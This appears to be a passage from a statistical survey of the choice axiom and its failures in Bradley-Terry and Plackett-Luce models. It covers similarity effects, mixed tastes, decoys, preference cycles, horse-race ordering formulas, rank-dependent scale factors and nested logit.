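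Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) reverse the example in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, so that the listener prefers Beethoven. If the listener picks either Beethoven recording over the Debussy three times in five, then with all three on offer we would expect 2/5 for the Debussy and 3/10 for each Beethoven. The Debussy is now the most popular recording, although it loses to either Beethoven in a pair. This is a worse problem than a change in the odds, because the order of the options has changed too.

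In the usual version today, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter is equally likely to choose either option in any pair, so all three have equal worths and the model predicts that the commuter will choose each a third of the time. A sensible commuter would drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

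The same thing happens with rankings. If the two buses are duplicates, a commuter who ranks all three options will never put the car between them.

| Order | Plackett-Luce with equal worths | True duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Car, red, blue | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Car, blue, red | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Red, car, blue | 1/6 | 0 |
| Blue, car, red | 1/6 | 0 |
| Red, blue, car | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Blue, red, car | 1/6 | 1/4 |

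Under Plackett-Luce, the car falls between the buses in a third of rankings. But in both columns each option ranks above every other option exactly half the time, so no test based on pairwise comparisons could distinguish the columns.

Worths fitted to the right-hand column depend on which part of the data the analyst uses. If each bus has a worth of 1, the car's worth is 1 based on the pairs, 2 based on first choices alone, and 0.78 based on a Plackett-Luce fit to the complete rankings. The last figure is below 1 because a car in last place has lost two successive choices, while a car in first place has won only one. If the model were right, all three methods would approach the same worth as the data grew, so a large disagreement between them is a warning that the model may be wrong.

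Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help. With independent normal noise, three options with equal utilities are still each chosen a third of the time. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains why, using a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. People choose the pony half the time whether they are offered one bicycle or both, so the probabilities with all three on offer are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A model that gives each option a single number and ignores similarity must give the pony a higher number than the first bicycle, because people choose the pony more often when all three are on offer. The model then predicts that people will choose the pony over the second bicycle more often than they choose the first bicycle over the second. But people choose the second bicycle half the time in either pairing.

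The model has no noise term that similar options share. McFadden explains that the choice between a pony and either of two bicycles depends mainly on whether somebody likes animals or machines, and this taste affects both bicycles equally. A person who definitely prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other. When they compare the two bicycles, the shared taste cancels out and only small differences remain.

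### Should duplicates be merged first?

A defender of the axiom can reply that the red and blue buses are a single option. The analyst should have listed only "car" and "bus", with equal worths, and the probability of choosing the car would then have stayed at one half. The choice between the two buses can be modelled separately. This is a fair reply to the bus example, and removing exact duplicates from a list of options before fitting worths is good practice.

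Merging options is less useful when they are merely similar. Suppose that on half of all days the commuter doesn't care which bus they take, and on the other half they treat the buses as separate options, perhaps because one stops nearer to a shop. They then drive on 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12 of days, or about 42%. The model predicts 50% if the analyst merges the buses and 33% if they are kept separate. Most similar products fall in this range, and the analyst would need to know how similar they are before deciding what counts as an option.

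Merging also requires the analyst to know which options belong together. Rieskamp and colleagues similarly argue that the predictions of models that sort options into groups shouldn't be extended to new choices if nobody can define the groups in advance. A bus company also can't merge the red bus with the blue one if it wants to know how many people will ride the red bus.

### Experiments with similar options

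Debreu's argument relies on intuition about what people would do. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak designed a 1963 experiment, *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*, to test it and decide between two models. Their example is someone who usually chooses tea over coffee and then sees a tray with one cup of tea and two cups of coffee.

An experiment like this needs much less data than a general test of IIA, because the two predictions are far apart. If the person chooses tea over coffee 60% of the time, the axiom predicts that they will take tea from the tray 43% of the time, whereas someone who sees the coffees as duplicates will take it 60% of the time. If the 60% were already known, about 65 choices from the tray would usually be enough to show which prediction is correct.

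Most of the early experiments used pairs and looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno (1971) asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars, so some pairs were much more alike than others. Rieskamp and colleagues report that 46% of the possible triples violated strong stochastic transitivity. They report 25% for a 1961 experiment on gambles with different variances, and 26% for a 1962 experiment in which people gambled for cigarettes.

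These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because observed proportions vary by chance. If all the options were equally good, the true probabilities would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but about three-quarters of the observed triples would still violate it. In a quarter of triples, the observed majorities would form a cycle. In the rest, the condition requires the most lopsided result to be between the best and worst options, which would happen only a third of the time. Rumelhart and Greeno also fitted Luce's model to all 36 pairs and rejected it in a formal test, which is stronger evidence.

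The violations also follow a pattern. Rieskamp and colleagues describe three gambles from a 1992 experiment by Barbara Mellers and others, each worth about 87 cents on average.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

People chose A over B 59% of the time and B over C 72% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires them to choose A over C at least 72% of the time, and the product rule requires 79%. They chose A over C only 51% of the time, and the result was similar whether or not they played for real money.

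Mellers and Biagini later argued that this happens because B and C are similar. Their chances of winning are nearly the same, so people concentrate on the prizes, where B looks much better. A and C differ in both chance and prize, and neither feature dominates the comparison. Similarly, somebody choosing between two jobs with similar salaries will probably pay more attention to the commute.

This kind of similarity affects the noise in a comparison even when no option is a duplicate. In a 1985 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, people chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but the results typically varied by about 5 cents for one and about 50 cents for the other.

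| Gamble | Chosen over losing 1 cent for sure | Chosen over gaining 1 cent for sure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 75% | 30% |
| High-risk | 56% | 50% |

In the first column the low-risk gamble looks better, with odds of 3 compared with 1.27. In the second it looks worse, with odds of 0.43 compared with 1. No set of worths can fit both columns. Busemeyer and Townsend's explanation is that a one-cent difference is easy to notice beside a gamble that varies by 5 cents, but almost invisible beside one that varies by 50, so choices involving the high-risk gamble are always close to even. Merging similar options can't fix this, since every choice was between two plainly different options.

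### People with different tastes

The axiom can also fail for a group even when every member obeys it. Suppose half of a population has worths of 8, 1 and 1 for X, Y and Z, and the other half has worths of 1, 8 and 1. People in the first half choose X over Z with probability 8/9, and people in the second half do so with probability 1/2. The table shows the pooled results.

| | First half | Second half | Pooled |
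|---|---|---|---|
| X from {X, Z} | 0.889 | 0.500 | 0.694 |
| Z from {X, Z} | 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.306 |
| Odds of X over Z in the pair | 8 | 1 | 2.27 |
| X from {X, Y, Z} | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| Z from {X, Y, Z} | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Odds of X over Z in the triple | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

The pooled odds of choosing X over Z double when Y joins the choice set, although no individual's odds change. When only X and Z are on offer, half the people can't choose their favourite, and they choose X and Z equally often. Most of them choose Y once it is available, so the people who still choose X or Z are mainly those whose favourite is X.

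The pooled odds are 1 for X over Y and 2.27 for each of them over Z. These odds satisfy the product rule exactly, so the problem again doesn't show up in the pairs. An analyst with only pairwise data would estimate worths in the proportions 25, 25 and 11, and would predict that Z gets 18% of the choices when all three are available, but it actually gets 10%.

Pooling also violates the ranking postulate. If people rank the three options by repeated choice, those who put X first are eight times as likely to come from the first half of the population as from the second, so they put Y above Z only 54% of the time, compared with 69% when X isn't on offer. In a mixed population, a person's first choice is evidence of their tastes, but Plackett-Luce doesn't use that evidence in its probabilities for second place.

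Differences in taste between people can also produce Debreu's pattern. In an example from Rieskamp and colleagues, a luxurious car and a cheap car split the market equally because half the buyers care mostly about price. A second cheap car then takes its customers from the first, and the luxurious car keeps its share. This can happen even if no buyer sees the two cheap cars as duplicates.

Data with one choice per person can't separate the two explanations. McFadden points out that a person who draws new tastes at random for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed tastes, each of whom chooses once. Telling them apart requires several choices from the same person. If the odds of X over Z stay at 8 for one person and at 1 for another, the population is mixed. Choice-set confounding, where people see options that already suit them, can also make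 the explanations harder to separate, but here everybody saw the same sets.

### What one set of worths does with mixed tastes

People often fit Bradley-Terry to pooled data anyway, to get an overall order. If every pair has met equally often, that order has a simple description: it ranks items by their total wins. This follows from the likelihood equations. With m comparisons of each pair, the log-likelihood is

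(sum over items of wins of i × uᵢ) − m × (sum over pairs of ln(exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)))

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each utility is zero, which gives

wins of i = m × (sum over rivals j of wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ))

Each item's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. If item i has a higher estimated worth than item k, then i has a better predicted chance than k against every other rival, and a better than even chance against k itself. So i's predicted total is higher than k's, and its actual total must be too. The order of the worths is therefore the order of total wins, which is the Borda order from the previous section.

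Fang and colleagues mention that, among all tables of pairwise probabilities that give the items the same average scores, the Bradley-Terry table has the greatest total entropy, meaning that it leaves who beats whom as uncertain as those scores allow. With balanced data, the estimates depend only on how many times each item won, not on which rivals it beat.

The discarded details are only noise if Bradley-Terry is correct, but they can matter a great deal in a mixed population. For example, three of the five ballots in the discussion of Arrow's condition have the order A, B, C, and two have the order B, C, A. When each ballot is split into its three pairs, A beats B by three ballots to two and beats C by the same margin, so a majority prefers A to each rival. But B beats C on all five ballots, so B has seven wins in total and A has six.

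| Item | Wins | Estimated worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3.46 |
| B | 7 | 4.69 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

The fitted model ranks B first and gives A a 42% chance of beating B, although A won 60% of their comparisons. Whether B should come first is partly a question of values. B never finishes last, which some people would consider more important than A's narrow majority over B. An analyst who chooses Bradley-Terry because it is the standard method may not realise that the choice involves a value judgement.

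The order can also depend on how often each pair is compared. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, but all the percentages stay the same, the estimated worths become 4.71 for A, 3.45 for B and 1 for C, so A now comes first. If the model were correct, extra comparisons between A and B would make the estimates more precise without moving them in any particular direction. When the model is wrong, the estimates are a compromise between conflicting results, and the pairs with the most data have the most influence.

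### Decoys

So far, each person's opinion of an option has stayed the same whatever else was on offer. The attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982, suggests that it sometimes changes. They added a decoy to a choice between two options. The decoy was worse in every respect than one of them but not than the other.

For example, a traveller might choose between these hotels:

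| Hotel | Guest rating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | £140 |
| Q | 7 | £90 |
| Decoy | 8 | £150 |

P beats the decoy on both rating and price. Q is cheaper than the decoy but has a lower rating. Suppose P and Q each get half the choices when they are the only hotels, and adding the decoy changes the shares to 56% for P, 40% for Q and 4% for the decoy. The odds of P over Q rise from 1 to 1.4, which violates IIA. P's share also rises, from 50% to 56%, even though people have more hotels to choose from. One explanation is that people have an easy reason to choose P because it is clearly better than the decoy.

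Shared noise and mixed tastes can't explain such a rise. Consider any random utility model in which each option's utility and noise don't depend on the choice set. A person chooses P from the three hotels only if P's total is higher than both Q's and the decoy's. Whenever that happens, P's total is higher than Q's, so the same person would also have chosen P from the pair. It follows that

P(P from {P, Q, decoy}) ≤ P(P from {P, Q})

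This property, called regularity, holds for any noise distribution and any correlation between the noises. It also holds for mixed populations, because averaging over people who each satisfy the inequality can't reverse it. The bus example satisfies regularity, since adding the red bus leaves the car's share unchanged and halves the blue bus's share. The decoy effect is more damaging because it violates regularity, so no noise distribution can account for it.

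The inequality does require the two choice sets to go to similar people, so researchers assign the sets at random.

### Compromises

Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. Rieskamp and colleagues summarise his study of three cameras: one good but expensive, one cheap but poor, and one in the middle. When people saw only two of them, they were roughly indifferent, but when they saw all three, they chose the middle one more often than either of the others.

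This violates IIA, but it needn't violate regularity. Suppose people split evenly between any two of the cameras, but when all three are offered, 45% choose the middle one and 27.5% choose each of the others. The odds of choosing the middle camera over the expensive one rise from 1 to 1.64, even though the middle camera's share falls from 50% to 45%. A random utility model with the right mixture of rankings can reproduce these numbers.

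Those rankings follow from Yellott's formula for three items, and they require 45% of people to rank the middle camera last. These people would put either the best and most expensive camera or the worst and cheapest one first, and the opposite extreme second. It is hard to believe that so many buyers think this way. If nobody ranked the middle camera last, anyone who preferred the expensive camera to the middle one would have to rank the expensive one first of all three. The expensive camera would then keep its half of the choices when all three were on offer. The cheap one would also keep its half, and the middle camera would get nothing.

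Amos Tversky and Simonson proposed a different explanation in 1993. In their model, people compare each option with the others on offer and give extra weight to its disadvantages. This weight is assumed to grow faster than the disadvantage, so one large disadvantage counts for more than two that are half the size. The middle camera is slightly worse in quality than the expensive one and costs slightly more than the cheap one. Each extreme camera has a large disadvantage compared with the other extreme, so the middle camera's disadvantages count for the least when all three are on offer.

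Rieskamp and colleagues prove that this theory can't explain why similar options take choices from each other. They also prove that Tversky's earlier theory, elimination by aspects, which does explain this effect, can't explain compromises. The two effects work in opposite directions. A new camera close to the middle one might take some of its buyers, or might attract buyers to the middle one by making it look like a sensible compromise. An analyst who knows only that IIA fails can't tell which to expect.

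### How reliable are these effects?

In 2006, Rieskamp and colleagues wrote that numerous studies and robust examples contradicted IIA. Later work suggests that the attraction effect is more limited than it had seemed. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported experiments in which decoys worked when numbers described the options but usually failed when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly. Also in 2014, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which gave reliable results.

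Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the attraction effect occurs only when people notice that one option beats the decoy and don't already have a strong preference between the two non-decoy options. These conditions are reasonable, but they exclude many real decisions. Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling (2018) found the opposite effect in some judgements about visual displays, where a decoy made the option that beat it less popular. In 2021 Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett reported no attraction effect in more naturalistic choices.

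Decoys are therefore a bigger worry for a website that lists products by price and rating than for a panel that tastes wines. Even if the doubts about decoys are justified, the axiom still fails, because duplicates and mixed tastes violate it without changing how people see an option.

### Preference cycles

Some people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a sensible rule that produces such cycles. An employer comparing two applicants picks the one with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points. Otherwise the employer treats the scores as equal, because such tests aren't perfectly reliable, and picks the applicant with more experience.

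| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| P | 118 | 6 |
| Q | 120 | 4 |
| R | 122 | 2 |

The employer picks P over Q and Q over R on experience, but R over P on intelligence.

Tversky looked for the same pattern in choices between five gambles, which ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances on cards as parts of a disc, so that small differences were hard to see. He expected people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes and distant ones by their chances of winning. Eight students made each comparison 20 times over five weeks.

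The first student chose each gamble over the one with the next-lower prize 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time. By the product rule, they should have chosen the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble more than 99% of the time, but they did so only 15% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would make the student look almost indifferent, even though their preferences were clear and repeatable. All five gambles won about half their comparisons, so the estimated worths are nearly equal and no predicted probability is above about 56%.

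Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time. He rejected it at the 5% level for five of the eight students. But he was asking whether reliable cycles could occur, not how common they are, and he had picked these eight from 18 for showing signs of cycles in a preliminary session. Earlier experiments had found no significant violations. Among 36 other students, 13 met his criterion for a cycle with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart.

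In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again preselected the participants, choosing 15 out of 36. About 31% of their triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would expect if weak stochastic transitivity held and the intransitive triples arose by chance. None of the participants realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few firmly denied it.

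Such results could also arise if a person has a consistent order at every moment but changes it from one occasion to the next. The majority of their choices could then form a cycle even though no single order does. Any consistent order must break a cycle of five preferences in at least one place, so the five probabilities can't add up to more than 4. For Tversky's first student they add up to 4.10, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could explain a much larger excess. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that changing but consistent preferences can account for most data of this kind. Bradley-Terry fails under either explanation because it doesn't allow majority choices to form a cycle.

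Similarity judgements can form cycles, as preferences can. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found that people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A.

Groups can produce cycles without any help from their members, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equal groups all follow Bradley-Terry, with these worths:

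| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 61% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same worth. A researcher has to ask the same people about all three pairs, preferably more than once, to find out whether individuals have cyclic preferences or the cycle comes from pooling people with different preferences.

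## Are lower places chosen by the same rule as the first?

In most data researchers have examined, the rule seems to change at least a little. Plackett-Luce uses the same worths at every stage of a ranking. If A's odds over D are 4 to 1 for first place, they are also 4 to 1 for second or tenth place, provided both are still available. In horse races and surveys, the odds for lower places are usually closer to even. This may be because people take less care over lower places, but the same pattern can appear when they take equal care throughout.

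### Second and third place in horse races

Gamblers can bet on which horses will finish second and third as well as on the winner. In 1973 David Harville proposed a way to calculate the chances of any finishing order from the win probabilities alone, in *Assigning Probabilities to the Outcomes of Multi-Entry Competitions*. For the first two places, his formula is

P(i first, j second) = wᵢ × wⱼ / (1 − wᵢ)

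where wᵢ is the probability that horse i wins. This is Plackett-Luce with worths that add up to 1. In practice, a horse's win probability is usually estimated by its share of the money that gamblers bet on the winner.

Harville's formula follows if running times are independent and exponential, as in the arrival model described earlier. Two rival models change the distribution of the times:

- Henery (1981) used normal times, which amounts to applying Thurstone's normal model to a race.
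- Stern (1990) imagined horses scoring points at random moments, with each horse finishing when it has r points. With r = 1 this is Harville's model, and as r grows it approaches Henery's.

The models differ in the chance they give a beaten favourite of coming second. A favourite that loses has probably run worse than usual, whereas an outsider that loses has probably run as usual, so losing should lower our estimate of the favourite's chance of coming second. But if finishing times are exponential, the times remaining after the winner finishes have the same distributions as at the start, so the defeat doesn't change the favourite's odds against the other losers.

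*An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions* (Lo and Bacon-Shone, 1992) compared the three models on the first three finishers in real races. The table shows how much higher the log-likelihood was under each of the other two models than under Harville's.

| Races | Stern's model, with the best r they tried | Henery's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | +19.9 (r = 30) | +20.6 |
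| Meadowlands, New Jersey | +50.2 (r = 40) | +53.0 |
| Japan | +27.2 (r = 4) | −9.3 |

A gain of 20.6 means that the results were nearly a billion times as likely under Henery's model, so Harville's formula is almost certainly wrong for these races. The improvement per race is modest, though. On average, Henery's model made the first three places at Meadowlands about 11% more likely, and Stern's made those in Japan about 2% more likely. Normal noise is not always better, since Henery's model did worse than Harville's in Japan.

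### The discount correction

Henery's and Stern's models need numerical integration. Lo and Bacon-Shone found a shortcut by comparing the odds that Henery's model gives for different places. The logarithm of one horse's odds over another for second place was nearly always about 0.76 times its value for first place. For third place they used 0.62. Their discount model therefore raises the worths to these powers:

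P(j second, given that i won) = wⱼ^0.76 / (sum of w^0.76 over all horses except i)

The formula for third place is the same, except that it uses an exponent of 0.62 and leaves out the first two finishers. Odds of 4 to 1 between two competitors for first place become 2.9 to 1 for second and 2.4 to 1 for third.

Suppose a ten-horse race has a favourite with a 40% chance of winning, four middling horses with 12% each, and five outsiders with 2.4% each. The table gives each horse's chance of finishing in exactly second or third place.

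| Horse | Second: Harville | Second: discount | Third: Harville | Third: discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 26.7% | 21.1% | 16.6% | 13.1% |
| Each middling horse | 14.4% | 14.0% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Each outsider | 3.1% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

Harville's formula overestimates the favourite's chances of finishing second and third, and underestimates the outsiders' chances. It gives the favourite an 83% chance of finishing in the first three, compared with 74% under the discount model. On the Hong Kong and Meadowlands data, the discount model fitted about as well as Henery's full model.

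The powers vary with the number of horses and differ between Hong Kong and Japan. In Hong Kong, Henery's model implied powers of about 0.67 and 0.52 for races with four horses, and 0.79 and 0.68 for races with fourteen. For Japan, where Stern's model with r = 4 fitted best, the corresponding powers are 0.88 and 0.81, which are closer to Harville's 1.

The worths come from gamblers' bets, but gamblers' mistakes probably do not explain the errors in Harville's formula. Lo and Bacon-Shone (2008), in *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing*, found that gamblers at American tracks bet too little on favourites and too much on outsiders. Correcting the win probabilities for this would increase the favourites' worths, so Harville's formula would overrate them even more for second place. The formula also failed at the Hong Kong tracks, which showed little or no such bias.

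Models that fit better haven't always given better betting results. Lo and Bacon-Shone report that the Henery and Stern models improved long-term returns at some tracks, but that Harville's model did slightly better for one type of bet in a small dataset.

### Weaker preferences at lower ranks

Survey researchers often use the rank-ordered logit model, which is Plackett-Luce with worths calculated from the items' attributes. For cars, the utility might be

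uᵢ = −0.2 × (price in thousands of pounds) + 0.5 × (range in hundreds of miles)

and the worth is exp(uᵢ). A £25,000 car with a range of 200 miles has a utility of −4, and a £30,000 car with a range of 300 miles has a utility of −4.5. The cheaper car's odds over the other are exp(0.5), or 1.65. The analyst estimates the coefficients, here −0.2 and 0.5, from people's rankings. Marketing researchers call this the exploded logit, because it splits each ranking into a series of choices.

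If the model is right, the coefficients should be about the same whether the analyst uses only first choices or complete rankings. Chapman and Staelin found in 1982 that they often weren't. Hausman and Ruud observed in 1987 that the coefficients tended to shrink towards zero as they included each lower place, as if people became less sure of their preferences further down the list. They gave each stage its own scale factor:

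P(i chosen at stage m) = exp(σₘuᵢ) / (sum of exp(σₘu) over the items left)

The first factor, σ₁, is fixed at 1. A lower factor at a later stage means noise matters more there. With a factor of 0.67, the cheaper car's odds fall from 1.65 to 1.40. This is the same correction as in the discount model, since raising a worth to the power 0.67 multiplies its utility by 0.67. Later studies have often found that the factors fall from one stage to the next. The usual explanation is that ranking many items is tiring or that people care less about items they dislike.

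But preferences can change between stages without getting weaker. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, analysed a survey in which 475 physicians ranked eight kinds of life support by how willing they would be to withdraw them. The analysis estimated separate utilities for the first four places and for the rest. The two sets clearly differed (χ² = 74.3 with 7 degrees of freedom), but the standard deviation of the utilities fell only from 0.810 for the early places to 0.767 for the late ones, much less than it would have if the physicians had ranked the late places carelessly.

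Allison and Christakis also point out that differences between people can look like differences between stages. This happened in the earlier example of a population with two kinds of taste, where nobody chose second place less carefully than first.

### How careful people can look careless

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, show that the wrong noise distribution can also produce shrinking coefficients. In their simplest example, three items X, Y and Z have utilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 0. Each person adds independent noise to each utility, equally likely to be anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, and ranks the items by their totals. Out of every 96 people, on average, the orders are

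| Order | People |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 44 |
| X, Z, Y | 20 |
| Y, X, Z | 20 |
| Y, Z, X | 5 |
| Z, X, Y | 5 |
| Z, Y, X | 2 |

X comes first for 64 people, Y for 25 and Z for 7, so the odds of Y over Z for first place are 25 to 7, or 3.57. Among the 64 people who put X first, 44 put Y second and 20 put Z second, so the odds of Y over Z for second place are only 2.2. The odds of X over Z also fall, from 9.1 for first place to 4 for second place among those who put Y first. Each person read the whole ranking from a single set of totals and made no mistakes, but an analyst who assumes Gumbel noise would conclude that people were less careful about second place.

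When Yan and Yoo simulated samples of 500 such people, the estimated scale factor for second place averaged 0.65, and the usual test for consistent ranking wrongly rejected consistency in 79% of the samples. With normal noise and five items, the factors for second, third and fourth place averaged 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63, the pattern that increasing fatigue would produce. With Gumbel noise, the factors stayed close to 1.

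The racing results support Yan and Yoo's argument. The powers of 0.76 and 0.62 in Henery's model come entirely from using normal noise instead of Gumbel noise. The model doesn't include any effect from jockeys easing off, though they might do so once a horse can't win.

In *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues looked for evidence that survey respondents are careful by fitting a model with normal noise to two real surveys. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. Three of the four scale factors after the first stage differed significantly from 1 at the 10% level with Gumbel noise, and none did with normal noise. In the second, operators in Hong Kong gave 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses. The factors were closer to 1 with normal noise than with Gumbel noise, but still significantly below 1.

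Nair and colleagues take the first survey as very strong evidence that the noise distribution, rather than unreliable ranking, caused the shrinkage. That seems too confident for 91 students, especially as the estimated factors still generally fell from stage to stage under normal noise. Assuming normal noise can also mask real carelessness. When Nair and colleagues simulated careful people with Gumbel noise, the normal model's coefficients grew as more places were included. If real respondents had Gumbel noise and also became careless, this growth could cancel the shrinkage caused by carelessness.

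An experimenter could separate the explanations without knowing the noise distribution by randomly assigning people either to rank all the items or to compare only pairs. If people read their rankings from a single set of totals, Y should rank above Z in the full rankings as often as people choose Y over Z in the pairs. If people become careless near the bottom, pairs of unpopular items should be closer to 50-50 in the full rankings than in the paired comparisons. Mixed tastes wouldn't bias this test, because both groups would have the same mixture.

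### Using only the first few places

The simplest remedy is to treat each ranking as a top-k ranking and ignore the order below place k. This avoids careless answers near the bottom, but it can discard a lot of information. The next table shows how much of a complete ranking's information the first places contain if Plackett-Luce is correct and all items have equal worths.

| Places used | Four items | Ten items |
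|---|---|---|
| First only | 39% | 13% |
| First two | 74% | 25% |
| First three | 100% | 38% |
| First five | – | 62% |

With ten items, an analyst who uses only first choices needs nearly eight times as many people as one who uses complete rankings to get the same accuracy. Yan and Yoo's simulations with five items agree with this kind of calculation. In them, first choices from 300 people gave about the same accuracy as complete rankings from 100.

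Dropping the lower places may still improve predictions of first choices, even though it loses information. In the example with X, Y and Z, fitting worths to first choices gives Z its correct 7.3% chance of coming first, while fitting them to complete rankings gives Z 10.3%, and a larger sample doesn't remove the error. An analyst who only needs to predict first choices therefore has a good reason to drop the lower places if including them changes the coefficients.

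### Giving each stage its own scale

Giving each stage its own scale factor keeps all the places in the analysis. Ranking ten items takes nine choices, and the first factor is fixed, so this adds eight parameters. The extra parameters make the other estimates less precise. In simulations by Nair and colleagues, adding lower places improved precision less when each stage had its own scale.

The result about deleting items also no longer holds when scale factors are used. Suppose A, C and D have worths of 4, 2 and 1, and the power for second place is 0.76. A beats D 80% of the time when only those two compete, but ranks above D only 78% of the time when C competes too. If an analyst combines rankings of different lengths, the worths therefore mean slightly different things in each. Henery's model avoids this problem because a horse's running time doesn't depend on which other horses run.

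A scale factor can't describe the physicians' rankings well either, since their preferences changed without becoming much weaker. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) offers a more flexible approach that doesn't assume any particular noise distribution. However, the errors of its main estimator shrink only in proportion to one over the cube root of the sample size, so halving them takes eight times as many people, compared with four times for an ordinary estimator.

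### Changing the order in which places are filled

People may find it easiest to choose their favourite, then their least favourite, and leave the middle until last. The extended Plackett-Luce model estimates the order in which they fill the places, called the reference order, along with the items' worths. *Bayesian analysis of ranking data with the constrained Extended Plackett-Luce model* (Mollica and Tardella, 2018) allows only reference orders in which each stage fills the best or worst place still empty. For ten items, this reduces the number of reference orders from 3,628,800 to 512.

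The model uses the same worths at every stage, even when people are filling last place. Suppose A, B, C and D have worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and people fill first place, then last, then second. The ranking A, B, C, D has probability

4/10 × 1/6 × 3/5 = 0.04

Suppose A, B, C and D have worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and people fill first place, then last, then second, each time choosing an item with probability proportional to its worth. Once A is in first place, B is three times as likely as D to be picked for last place, because its worth is three times as high. The most likely ranking is A, C, D, B, with probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133. Under this rule, B's high worth doesn't mean that people like it. The MaxDiff model avoids this oddity by using 1/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the worth of item i, when people choose the worst item.

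In *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model*, Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2020) allow any reference order and note that the worths then usually have no simple interpretation. They also found that very different reference orders can fit the same data almost equally well, which makes the best one hard to find. For incomplete data, the main drawback is that the model is defined only for complete rankings, so an analyst would have to discard every subset and top-k ranking.

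Johnson and colleagues fitted the model to Formula 1 results, where nobody chooses the places in any order, and treated the reference order only as a way to make the model more flexible. Powell's *Generalizing the Elo rating system for multiplayer games and races* fixes the direction in advance by treating each race as a series of rounds that eliminate the worst remaining competitor. This avoids estimating a reference order, but Luce's result about best and worst choices implies that it generally gives different predictions from ranking the same competitors from the top.

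## Which models relax the axiom, and do they predict better?

Models that relax the choice axiom usually predict new rankings better than Plackett-Luce, but the improvement is mainly in positions after the first. None of them handles every case where the axiom fails, and most need more data or more assumptions about the options.

### Nested logit

Nested logit puts similar options into groups called nests. A person first chooses a nest, then an option within it. If W is the total worth of the available items in item i's nest, the formula is

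P(i) = W^η / (sum of the same expression over all nests) × wᵢ / W

Each nest can have its own η, usually between 0 and 1. Suppose a car and two buses each have a worth of 1, and the buses share a nest. The car's probability is then 1/(1 + 2^η). This is 1/3 when η is 1, as under Plackett-Luce, and it approaches 1/2 as η approaches 0. With η = 0.485 it is 5/12, the same probability as for the commuter who treats the buses as duplicates on half of all days.

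The odds between two items in the same nest stay the same whatever other items are available. If the two items are in different nests, their odds change only when an item enters or leaves one of those nests. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) gives an example with invented sales of four drinks.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink 1 | 200 | 240 | off sale |
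| Drink 2 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Drink 3 | 100 | off sale | 120 |
| Drink 4 | 100 | off sale | 120 |

On Day 2 the two remaining drinks, 1 and 2, both gain 20%, as IIA requires. On Day 3, with drink 1 off sale, sales of drink 2 double, while drinks 3 and 4 gain only 20%. This suggests that drinks 1 and 2 share a nest. The shop couldn't have learned this from Day 2 because both drinks were still on sale, so to find nests it has to offer sets that include only some of the drinks in a nest.

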